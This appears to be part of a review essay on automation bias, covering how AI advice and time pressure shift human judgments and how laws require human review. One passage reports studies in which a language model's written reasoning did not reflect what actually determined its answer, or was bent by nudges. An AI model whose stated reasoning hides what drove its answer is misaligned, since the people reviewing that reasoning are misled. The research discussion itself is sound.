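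Two larger experiments found that giving reasons did not make advice more influential. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Everyone first read advice attributed to either ChatGPT or a moral advisor. When the advice attributed to ChatGPT included an argument, 70% of people advised to push thought pushing was right, compared with 27% of those advised not to. Without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. Advice attributed to the moral advisor had similar effects.

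As in the experiment with hotel prices and ratings, many people must have given an answer they would not have given in the other group. Some of them may have had no settled view to depart from, since few people have thought about whether to push a stranger off a bridge. The advice also came from a 2022 version of ChatGPT, and by the time Krügel and colleagues wrote their paper, ChatGPT declined to take a side on this dilemma.

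Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more familiar choices. In one, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. In their third study, 663 people rated what should be done on a 100-point scale, read a language model's advice to choose the selfish option, and rated it again. For some, the advice came with sensible reasons. For others, it came with a neutral restatement of the facts, to keep the length similar. These two groups moved an average of 8.4 points toward the selfish option, with no significant difference between them. The rest read absurd reasons, including a warning that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and moved about 7 points away from the selfish option.

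Landes and colleagues think people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. If they are right, both predictions about the housing officer are wrong. She would be responding mainly to the recommendation, so sensible reasons would neither restore her own weighing nor pull her further from it.

This could also explain why reasons mattered to Venerina and colleagues' participants. Those given no reasons heard a dozen answers that most people would reject, and some concluded that the AI needed more training. A sentence of philosophy may have made those answers seem good enough. But Krügel and colleagues found that advice without reasons swayed people even when it was to push a man to his death. The groups in the conformity experiment had only about 40 people each, so the larger studies are a better guide to whether reasons make much difference.

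### Whether people notice the influence

Distrust of AI doesn't seem to protect people from its influence. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants trusted human moral advisors more than AI but still tended to adjust their judgments toward the AI's advice. In an earlier study of 490 people by Landes and colleagues, half the participants first used a chatbot that gave useless advice, such as recommending interpretive dance to a student whose teammates weren't doing their share. The other half used a competent version. The first group rated their chatbot much less trustworthy than the second group rated theirs, but its later moral advice influenced them just as much.

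People may also misjudge why they followed advice. Participants who agreed with ChatGPT about the bridge rated its advice as more plausible than others rated the same advice from a "moral advisor", even though they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people accept advice to escape a painful choice and then find it convincing. In Landes and colleagues' third study, people said they were most willing to follow the model when it gave sensible reasons, but such reasons shifted their judgments no more than a recommendation without reasons did.

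Venerina and colleagues cite earlier work by Krügel and colleagues in which people underestimated how much ChatGPT had influenced them. In Venerina and colleagues' own interviews, one participant who had heard the AI's reasons acknowledged that there had been "something of a hint" but felt that the decision was entirely their own. That could be true if the participant weighed the argument and accepted it, but someone who simply deferred to the AI might say the same thing.

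### Advice that argues from a person's own values

An adviser can appeal to something a person cares about and still recommend an option that conflicts with her values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated agreement with a decision from agreement with the reasons for it. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work.

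For someone who puts kindness above achievement, the first chatbot recommended going to the party because being there shows care. The second also recommended going, but because it would help her reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself. When participants chose which chatbot they would ask about such a dilemma, they picked the third kind 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%.

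Shared reasons alone can't explain this preference. The first two chatbots both recommended the party, and participants had no detectable preference between them, even though only the first argued from kindness. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear the case for the other option in terms they respect. The preference faded when participants considered using the chatbots for new tasks. Participants also became more wary as the chatbots' role grew, turning down all three 12% of the time when they would only ask for advice and 38% of the time when the chatbot would act for them.

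The study measured which adviser people would choose, not what they decided after reading the advice. Park and colleagues inferred each person's favored option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have preferred to stay home all along. An argument in someone's own terms could show her what her values require, or it could make a departure from them hard to recognize. To find out which, researchers would have to record people's decisions before the advice, after it, and again some weeks later.

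### When the written reasoning did not produce the answer

Reading a model's reasons helps only if they are the ones that produced its answer. The housing officer's breakdown meets this condition because it is the calculation itself. A language model's written reasoning is more text from the same model, and it may not show what determined the answer.

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) added nudges to questions, such as an appeal to authority or to what most people think, and examined the reasoning in cases where a model gave in. On moral questions, the reasoning reached the correct conclusion in 16% of these cases, but the final answer followed the nudge. A careful reader could catch that mismatch. In about 82%, the nudge had also affected the reasoning, which supported the nudged answer and never reached the correct one.

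Suppose a caseworker asks a model about a report of neglect and mentions that her manager favors an investigation. The model may recommend investigating and give sensible reasons based on the child's safety. If she had not mentioned her manager, it might have recommended offering the family help, with equally sensible reasons. She may not be able to tell, even from a close reading of the model's reasoning, that her manager's opinion changed the recommendation.

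### What someone needs to know to apply her own values

The housing officer needs to know that the missed appointments changed the score by ten points. She can learn this from a breakdown of the score or from a statement that it would have been 65 without them. With either, she can replace the software's weighting with her own, just as a judge who knows how many points come from a defendant's age can avoid punishing him for his youth.

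She also needs to know which factors the score leaves out. If the parents look after a grandmother with dementia and the score doesn't include this, the breakdown won't show the omission, because it lists only the factors that receive points. Designers can't list everything a score leaves out, but they can list the omitted factors that officers raise most often.

A paragraph of reasons is less useful for this purpose. The paragraph about the family's tenancy contained no figure she could correct, and the larger experiments on moral advice suggest that a recommendation without reasons might have influenced her just as much. Written reasons can still help if they remind her of something she had forgotten or cite a record she can check.

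The case for breakdowns and counterfactuals rests more on logic than on experiments, because researchers have mostly tested explanations on wrong predictions. In a direct test, researchers would first ask officers how much missed appointments should count, then randomly assign each officer to see the score alone, the score with a breakdown, or the score with a paragraph of reasons. If breakdowns help people apply their own values, officers who think appointments are irrelevant should accept more of the families who missed them, and officers who agree with the deduction should decide as before. If the paragraph mainly persuades, both groups should become harsher toward those families.

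The caseworker can run a small version of such a test by deleting her manager's opinion and asking the model again. If the recommendation changes, that would suggest the opinion had an influence that the written reasoning did not reveal. A model's answers can vary between attempts, so she would have to try each version several times. She would also have to repeat the test for every other detail that might have mattered.

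## Whether more time and fewer cases would bring decisions back

A caseworker with forty reports waiting doesn't have time to ask a model the same question a dozen times to find out whether her manager's opinion changed its advice. She could if her agency halved her caseload, but whether her decisions would then move back toward her own values depends on how the time pressure had been affecting them.

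Pressure alone could make an officer's decisions depart from her values. In a hurry, she may forget that a family looks after a grandmother with dementia, whether or not there is a recommendation on the screen. Or pressure may only make her more likely to accept a recommendation. She might weigh the case her own way even in one minute if she saw no recommendation, but accept one if it was there. Hiding the recommendation might then help as much as giving her more time. Researchers have to vary both the time and the aid to distinguish these explanations. Several have done so, though almost always with questions that have a right answer.

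### Pathologists against a countdown

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in images of tissue. Doctors need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumor cells. The experts judged 20 images on their own, then the same 20 at least two weeks later with estimates from a working AI model. In each round, they faced a ten-second countdown for half the images.

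An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 aided judgments, or 7%, an expert who had been right without help ended up wrong along with the AI. In another 29, the AI's correct estimate led an expert to correct a mistake. Of the 38 harmful reversals, 19 happened under the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make them more common. It may have made them worse, since the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But with only 19 cases in each group and errors that varied widely, the difference could easily be due to chance.

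Nobody judged the images twice without the AI. Experts often disagree about tumor percentages, and one expert may well give different answers two weeks apart, so some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the advice.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used the same experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* to estimate how much weight the experts gave the AI. When the AI's estimate was ten points higher, an expert's final estimate was about 4.1 points higher without the countdown and 4.8 points higher with it. The experts' own first estimates counted for correspondingly less under the countdown. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports that their average confidence was nearly the same in both conditions, at 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

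Relying more on the AI when time was short may have been sensible. The countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had the AI. An expert who knows that a quick look has left her unsure has good reason to consider a second opinion. Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less.

A countdown also doesn't closely match the time pressure in a busy laboratory. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many samples to examine, and that they can choose which ones to spend longer on.

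### Seeing the answer first

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of time pressure on members of the public in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a set of logical rules. Each puzzle had a best medicine, worth one point, and could also have an adequate one, which treated fewer symptoms and was worth half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an adequate one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

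In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Half saw a clock throughout and a timer that suggested no more than a minute per puzzle. Some saw the AI's answer straight away, while others had to give their own answer first. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of wrong or merely adequate recommendations that people adopted.

| | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer | Average score, no timer | Average score, timer |
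|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer shown first | 41% | 59% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| AI's answer shown after their own | 36% | 44% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| No AI | – | – | 0.66 | 0.51 |

Time pressure clearly increased overreliance when people saw the AI's answer first, but the increase was smaller and less certain when they had to answer for themselves first. Scores hardly fell in either group, because the AI was right more often than not and following it saved time. The timer hurt people with no AI the most.

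Accepting an adequate medicine is like opening an investigation that a rushed caseworker could defend but would not have chosen. Swaroop and colleagues counted adequate and wrong recommendations together, so their figures don't show how many people settled for an adequate one.

People who adopted a lot of flawed advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten, with or without a timer. Personality questionnaires only weakly predicted who would do this. When Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two equal groups, the half that relied less on the AI outscored both the AI and the people working without it, even under time pressure, while the other half did not consistently do so. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the more reliant people scored about 70% if they had to answer before seeing the AI's answer, compared with 55% if they saw it first. Answering first took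 them longer but got them to do more of their own thinking.

The smaller experiment suggests that the effects of time pressure may not fade quickly once the pressure is removed. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who began without a timer worked faster once it appeared, and they kept up much of that pace after it disappeared. Practice could explain some of this, since people get faster at puzzles as they do more of them. But the caseworker might likewise keep using her shortcuts after the backlog that led her to adopt them is gone.

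### When hurry reduces reliance

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on software. Rosbach and colleagues cite one by Stephen Rice and colleagues in which it did, and another by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey in which people under time pressure relied on software less.

Researchers disagree even about the results of a single study. Cao and colleagues had people answer first and then see an AI's suggestion, and limited the time for each stage separately. Swaroop and colleagues report that giving people less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less, while Romeo and Conti, whose review covers the same study, report that it made the AI's influence stronger. They agree that the effect depended on the task.

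Time pressure may make people rely less on an algorithm if they answer before seeing its recommendation, because they can save time by keeping their own answer. If they see the recommendation first, they could save time by accepting it.

### Interruptions and harder cases

Doctors and caseworkers also face interruptions and complicated files. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested the effects of both in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They gave 120 medical students nine imaginary patients each. Each patient had a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The software gave correct warnings for some patients and none for others. For the rest, it missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one.

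Students missed the dangerous medicine in 78% of cases when the software failed to flag it, compared with 49% when they had no warnings. They left out a safe medicine in 64% of cases when the software wrongly warned against it, compared with 7% without warnings. Interrupting students to make them calculate a dose did not significantly change how often they made these errors, and neither did giving them a longer history and eight medicines to check instead of three.

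This is evidence against the idea that people follow software only when they are overloaded. It is weaker evidence that overload doesn't matter, because the complicated cases may not have been hard enough to overload the students. Students who got no warnings missed 46% of the dangerous medicines in the simple cases and 48% in the complicated ones, so the extra information made little difference to them.

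Experiments where time pressure makes people worse at the task have a different problem. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. They changed their answer in 17.7% of the two-second trials and 14.8% of the ten-second trials.

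By a rough calculation, more than half of that increase in switching came about because hurried people disagreed with the system more often, not because they gave way more readily. The averages imply that people's first answers were right about 63% of the time after two seconds and 68% after ten, so hurried people had more mistakes to correct. They gave way in an estimated 45% of disagreements after two seconds and 42% after ten. People under pressure did not accept significantly more of the system's errors, but the system made only two errors in each condition, too few to rule out a difference.

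### How earlier flags change the response to the next one

Too many warnings can make people stop heeding them. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) describe how this might happen to a judge who uses a decision aid. When the aid recommends something other than what she would decide without it, she follows it with some probability, which they call her responsiveness. Earlier evaluations mostly treated responsiveness as a fixed trait of each judge, but Raji and Liu let it depend on the cases she has already seen.

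In their capacity model, a person can act on only so many warnings, so her responsiveness falls as the share of earlier cases flagged "high risk" rises:

chance of following = baseline − f(share of earlier cases flagged)

Here f can be any function that grows with the share. Suppose a child welfare screener has a baseline of 90% and loses one percentage point for each percentage point of earlier reports that the software flagged. The software then flags a report that she would close if she were working alone, and recommends an investigation. If it is the 11th report of the day and the software flagged one of the first ten, her chance of investigating is 80%. If the same report, with the same score and family history, is the 41st and the software flagged 24 of the first 40, her chance is 30%.

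The length of the queue makes no difference in this model. If the software had flagged only four of the first 40 reports, her chance of investigating the 41st would still be 80%.

Ignoring a flag might bring her closer to her values, since in the model she then does what she would have done without the software. She may also have a good reason to investigate fewer cases when she is busy. Suppose she thinks leaving a child in danger is three times as bad as a needless investigation, so her threshold for investigating is a 25% risk. On a busy day, each investigation also takes an investigator away from another family, which she considers as bad as one needless investigation. If the risk is p, the expected harm is (1 − p) + 1 if she investigates now and 3p if she closes the case. These are equal at a risk of 50%, so her threshold doubles although her values are the same. A change of threshold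 in an overloaded office is therefore not necessarily divergence.

Raji and Liu also model a loss of trust, in which each error a person discovers makes her less responsive to the software. They cite work by Wong and colleagues on software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where even a few bad predictions could lead clinicians to ignore the alerts. A screener who has stopped reading warnings may miss facts she would have considered important, so ignoring the software can also lead to bad decisions.

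In another of their models, people follow an aid only once they see it often enough. This matters for field trials such as one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a single judge saw the Public Safety Assessment only in even-numbered cases. Suppose a judge starts to follow recommendations once they appear in more than 60% of her cases. She would ignore them in a trial that showed them in half, so the trial would find no effect, but she would follow them all soon after the court adopted the tool for every case.

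Raji and Liu base these models on research in psychology and economics and explore them with simulations, so the results show what could happen in a queue, not how often it does. A child abuse hotline would be a good place to find out, because call volume varies while the software stays the same. Researchers could compare how screeners handled similar reports with the same score on busy and quiet days. They would have to check that busy days didn't bring different kinds of calls, and record how many investigators were free, since a shortage could change decisions for the reason just described.

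### How far the reviews support a workload effect

Reviews often list workload among the causes of overreliance. Romeo and Conti note that Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's review *Automation bias* (2011) named workload, complex tasks and time pressure as conditions that make overreliance more likely. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that people become complacent about software when other tasks compete for their attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that clinicians are least likely to catch errors when they are multitasking near the end of a shift with a system that is usually reliable.

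The experiments support the narrower claim that a tight time limit can make people give more weight to advice, particularly if they see it before forming a view. The evidence that a heavy caseload does the same is much weaker, because a countdown, an interruption and a long shift may affect people differently. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Sato and colleagues in which operators with a heavy workload still monitored an unreliable warning system.

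Decision aids don't necessarily give people more time to think. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026), a review of 21 studies with 2,885 participants, finds the best evidence of reduced workload for software that writes doctors' notes, though the doctors were volunteers who had adopted the software early. For software that reads scans or recommends treatment, the results were mixed, and some clinicians reported more work than before. The review rates the certainty of that evidence as very low. None of the 21 studies used a validated measure of automation bias, so they can't show whether clinicians with less work relied on software less.

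### From unchecked facts to unchecked priorities

Nearly all these experiments compare people's answers with a correct one, such as the percentage of tumor cells in an image or whether two photographs show the same face. The results support the claim that pressure draws people away from their values only if we assume that someone too rushed to notice a factual error in a recommendation will also be too rushed to notice that she disagrees with its priorities, and that more time would let her notice.

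The assumption is plausible for considerations that a recommendation leaves out. The housing officer needs time to ask who else lives with the family and to think about what caring for a grandmother means for them. It is less plausible for priorities she can see. If the screen shows that the software deducted ten points for missed appointments, she may object at once, although she would need twenty minutes to check whether the parents missed them.

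Hurry made the pathologists' own estimates less accurate, and the AI gave them useful information about the image, so they had another reason to rely on it, but that reason doesn't apply to values. The housing officer may also trust the software's count of bedrooms more when she is rushed, but being rushed gives her no reason to prefer the weight it gives missed appointments to her own.

Mistakes are an unreliable sign that decisions have departed from a person's values, for the same reason. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people missed targets at a rate 9.4 percentage points higher under high time pressure than under low, while their false alarm rate was only 4.0 points higher. People find less when they search a bag in a hurry, so the extra misses need not mean that they had come to care less about missing something dangerous, though they might suggest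 that if the trade-off were deliberate.

An experiment on values would have to remove such factual mistakes. Researchers could recruit several hundred housing officers and first have each one decide a set of cases without software or a time limit. Each officer would then review her decisions and say how much each consideration should count. Some weeks later, the officers would decide new cases whose files contain every relevant fact, all guaranteed by the researchers to be correct. Half the officers would see a recommendation that counts missed appointments against the family, and the rest would see no recommendation. The researchers would also randomly assign each officer either one or five minutes per case, and either ten or sixty cases, to separate the effects of too little time from those of a long queue.

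Officers who had said that missed appointments shouldn't count would be the most informative. The invented figures below show how often they might decide against their stated values, under different assumptions about how time pressure affects people.

| Effect of hurry | Five minutes, no recommendation | One minute, no recommendation | Five minutes, recommendation | One minute, recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
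| Leads people astray by itself | 5% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Strengthens the recommendation's pull | 5% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Makes people ignore the recommendation | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

If hurry moves officers away from their values regardless of the software, the recommendation adds five points however long they have, and more time would help with or without it. If hurry makes the recommendation more influential, its effect grows from five points to twenty when officers are rushed. More time would then help, but so might hiding the recommendation until the officer has made her own decision. If hurry makes officers ignore the recommendation, more time per case would take them further from their values, because they would have time to read the software's advice and be swayed by it.

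Afterward, the researchers could give the hurried officers five minutes per case and see whether they returned to their earlier judgments. They should also ask the officers again how much missed appointments ought to count, in case their values had changed along with their decisions. If officers still held their old values but kept deciding as they had when hurried, a lighter caseload would not be enough for existing staff, who would also have to unlearn their shortcuts. It might still protect new staff who had never worked that fast.

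## Whether required human review protects the reviewer's values

Giving a housing officer five minutes per case instead of one helps only if her job still includes judging cases for herself. Many laws and policies try to ensure that it does by allowing an agency or company to use software in serious decisions only if a person reviews the result. The hope is that a reviewer who knows the facts, has time to consider them and may overrule the software will use her own judgment. The housing officer would then ask about the grandmother with dementia, ignore the missed appointments and offer the family a home.

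According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians approve an AI system's outputs before anyone acts on them. AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality, describes the ideal as combining AI's efficiency with a person's judgment and awareness of context, but warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers.

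### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects anyone.

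An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign them. Giving that person real discretion doesn't solve the problem, because people often follow bad advice and reject good advice. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Requiring "meaningful" review, in which reviewers can disagree with the system, understand it and consider everything relevant, has limits too. Judges could already disagree with algorithms' advice, explanations often make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

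Agencies sometimes defend a narrow tool by saying that the reviewer can consider whatever it leaves out. Green replies that people give more weight to the factors a tool emphasizes, citing the bail and loan experiment and the sentencing experiment with poor and affluent defendants. If that is right, the agency is relying on the reviewer to restore a balance that she lost when she saw the score. The bail and loan results have other possible explanations, but the hotel experiment found a similar effect when only one feature had a number.

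Green also argues that requiring human review makes bad tools look acceptable. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court allowed COMPAS scores on the understanding that they would not determine the sentence. Green finds this circular, because courts have no reason to use scores that never change a sentence, and the court's assurance means little if the scores do. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

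Review duties also provide someone to blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the investigators were blamed by the technology companies and by the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Their punishment for following the software complicates the view that doing so is the safe choice for an official.

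Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why that algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human review works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. If the algorithm left out something essential, the agency would have to fix it or stop using it, rather than count on staff to override it.

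### What public approval cannot settle

The best reply to Green is that most of this evidence concerns factual mistakes, and a reviewer who predicts no better than the software may still be needed to apply values it lacks. Virginia's judges showed no sign of predicting better than their risk assessment, but they preserved most of their leniency toward young defendants by departing from it. If they did so out of mercy, their discretion protected their values even though it didn't improve accuracy.

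Building the missing consideration into the algorithm works for something common and easy to record, such as age, but not for a family circumstance that comes up once a year or a consideration that conscientious officials weigh differently.

Public approval also protects values other than the officer's. Suppose the city council holds hearings and approves the ten-point deduction for missed appointments. The deduction has democratic backing, which may matter more than what any one officer thinks. But she still believes that missed appointments are irrelevant, so turning the family away departs from her values.

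Green proposes to require evidence that review works, not to abolish it. A defender of review can therefore accept much of the argument and say that lawmakers have required reviewers but not the conditions reviewers need. Duke Health's *Comment* summarizes a version of this response by Davy van de Sande and colleagues, who list four conditions for clinicians: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene.

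Others, such as the legal scholar Nicholson Price, want less review. Under his proposal, which appears in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), developers would test medical AI with minimal supervision by clinicians, and experts would audit random samples once it was in use. One reason to consider this is that doctors sometimes reject accurate advice because it contradicts their first impression, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes. Random audits could catch wrong diagnoses, but they would miss a medically sound treatment that didn't fit what the patient wanted, unless the auditors also asked the patient.

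### What the rules require

The most widely copied rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. It gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". European regulators tried to prevent nominal human review from satisfying the rule by issuing guidance, quoted by Green, that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Under this guidance, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant information.

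The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The agency had not decided whether to lend, but the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign the refusal if the refusal depended strongly on the score. The court didn't specify how much time or freedom the employee should have.

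The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their outputs, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. McClune (2026) writes in *AI's human in the loop means you* that most global companies must now comply by December 2027, and complains that nobody has explained exactly how.

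Awareness and training may offer little protection. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, in which 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each then worked through six cases. Physicians whose AI gave accurate suggestions throughout averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose AI made planted errors in three cases averaged 73.3%. Because every physician took the course, the trial can't show how much it helped, but the errors still lowered the scores of physicians who had taken it.

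Colorado makes companies prove that a review was real. The state's law covers software used to "materially influence" important decisions such as hiring, and its attorney general adopted detailed rules in November 2026. Staney (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. If an employer looks at a score, ranking or recommendation before or during a decision, the state presumes that the software materially influenced it. To rebut this, the employer needs evidence that the person deciding independently analyzed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. A decision that went against the software also counts as evidence.

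In an example from the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the top name on the list.

| Reviewer's situation | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR Article 22, with guidance | Colorado, to rebut the presumption |
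|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Not named | Not named | Yes |
| Authority to disagree | Yes | Yes, in the guidance | Yes |
| Information | Yes, about the system | Yes, about the case, in the guidance | Yes, about the case |
| Protection from blame | No | No | No |

Of the three tests, only Colorado's mentions time, but no employer has to meet it. An employer that can't rebut the presumption may still use the software and leave its recruiters as rushed as before. The law then covers the tool, so the employer has to explain the tool's role to rejected candidates within 30 days and offer a human review, but only to those who ask for one. AI "may not assist" in that review, which makes it the closest thing in any of these rules to a decision by unaided judgment.

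CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology businesses, wanted a narrower law. It preferred California's test, which covers only software that will "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. The California and Colorado rules both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*. Byte Back (2026) reported that the two versions of the test in Colorado's August draft differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut.

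Enforcement is uncertain too. The attorney general's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, criticized this promise as vague and not binding. Staney reports that a court order has put enforcement on hold while a judge considers a challenge by the AI company xAI.

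None of these rules protects a reviewer who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong. Colorado gives employers a reason to tolerate some disagreement, since it helps them rebut the presumption, but the reviewer is still accountable for the mistake. Doctors may instead have an incentive to agree with the software. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that they could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they disagree.

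### Physicians and a failing AI

One recent trial gave reviewers most of what Colorado's test requires. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system also classified each recording. The physicians could replay a recording as often as they liked, and they made the final decision.

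The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but secretly controlled its answers. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In each of the last ten, the researchers also paired the sound with a picture of the sound from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

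Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Requiring reviewers to answer first is a common proposal for keeping them independent, because someone who has already formed a view should find it easier to notice bad advice.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. At first, the physicians did worse than the AI alone would have, which supports those who want less review. As the AI got worse, they outperformed it but did worse than physicians working without it. Some physicians answered before seeing the AI's answer. Their first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they were giving up correct answers after seeing the AI's.

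Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, physicians who decided first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The AI was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, so physicians who decided first ended up agreeing with it 48% of the time, and the others 35%. By a rough calculation, this gap could be chance, since each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. The trial is therefore better evidence that deciding first failed to help than that it did harm.

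Only six of the 48 physicians said afterward that they had noticed the AI getting worse, though 18 said so when the researchers asked directly.

### Why deciding first helped in other experiments

Deciding first did reduce overreliance in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment with sick aliens. Green also accepts that it can help, citing work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues and his own earlier experiments with Chen. Several differences between the alien and heart-sound tasks could explain the conflicting results.

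One is time pressure. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer made much more difference to the puzzle solvers when they were timed. The physicians had no time limit, so even those who saw the AI's answer first could think for as long as they wanted.

The puzzles also had explicit rules, so someone who had worked out the best medicine could check the rules to see why a different one was worse. A physician who thinks she heard a murmur has no such rules to check and can only listen again.

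The AI's reputation probably mattered as well. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. If they disagree about whether a sound is normal, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the AI is

(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) = 0.192 / 0.224, or about 86%.

Given what the researchers told her, she should switch. If she knew that the AI's accuracy had dropped to 50%, the same calculation would give 20%, and she should keep her own answer. By deciding first, she learns that she and the AI disagree, but not which of them to doubt. The physicians who decided first became less confident in their initial answers as the trial went on, although those answers did not become less accurate. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively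 suggest that the AI's stated accuracy led the physicians to question themselves instead of the AI.

This calculation doesn't apply to values. Nobody can tell the housing officer that the software is 96% accurate about how much missed appointments should count. If she decides that the family should get a home and then finds that the software gives the appointments more weight than she did, she may want to reconsider, but she has no comparable reason to assume the mistake is hers. Deciding first could therefore protect her values better than it protected the physicians' diagnoses.

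### When deference is wrong

Deferring to software may be wrong for reasons other than the errors it causes. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the "weak" kind, a reviewer follows the software without checking evidence against it that she could easily have checked, which they regard as negligence. In the "strong" kind, she considers the evidence against the software's advice and follows the advice anyway, treating the software as a higher authority than herself.

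In one example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, though he isn't confident. The software labels the applicant high risk. The officer knows that the software's data include too few gig workers, but he defers to it because it has usually been right.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong automation bias interferes with a person's autonomy. People act autonomously when the beliefs and values that guide them are their own. A loan officer who defers to software may be acting on a belief about the applicant that plainly conflicts with another belief he holds, and repeated deference could weaken his ability to revise his beliefs. Jovchevski and colleagues put more weight on a third argument, that when an organization encourages excessive trust in software, its staff find it harder to see themselves as entitled to decide. They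 add that people who make high-stakes decisions have a duty to exercise human judgment.

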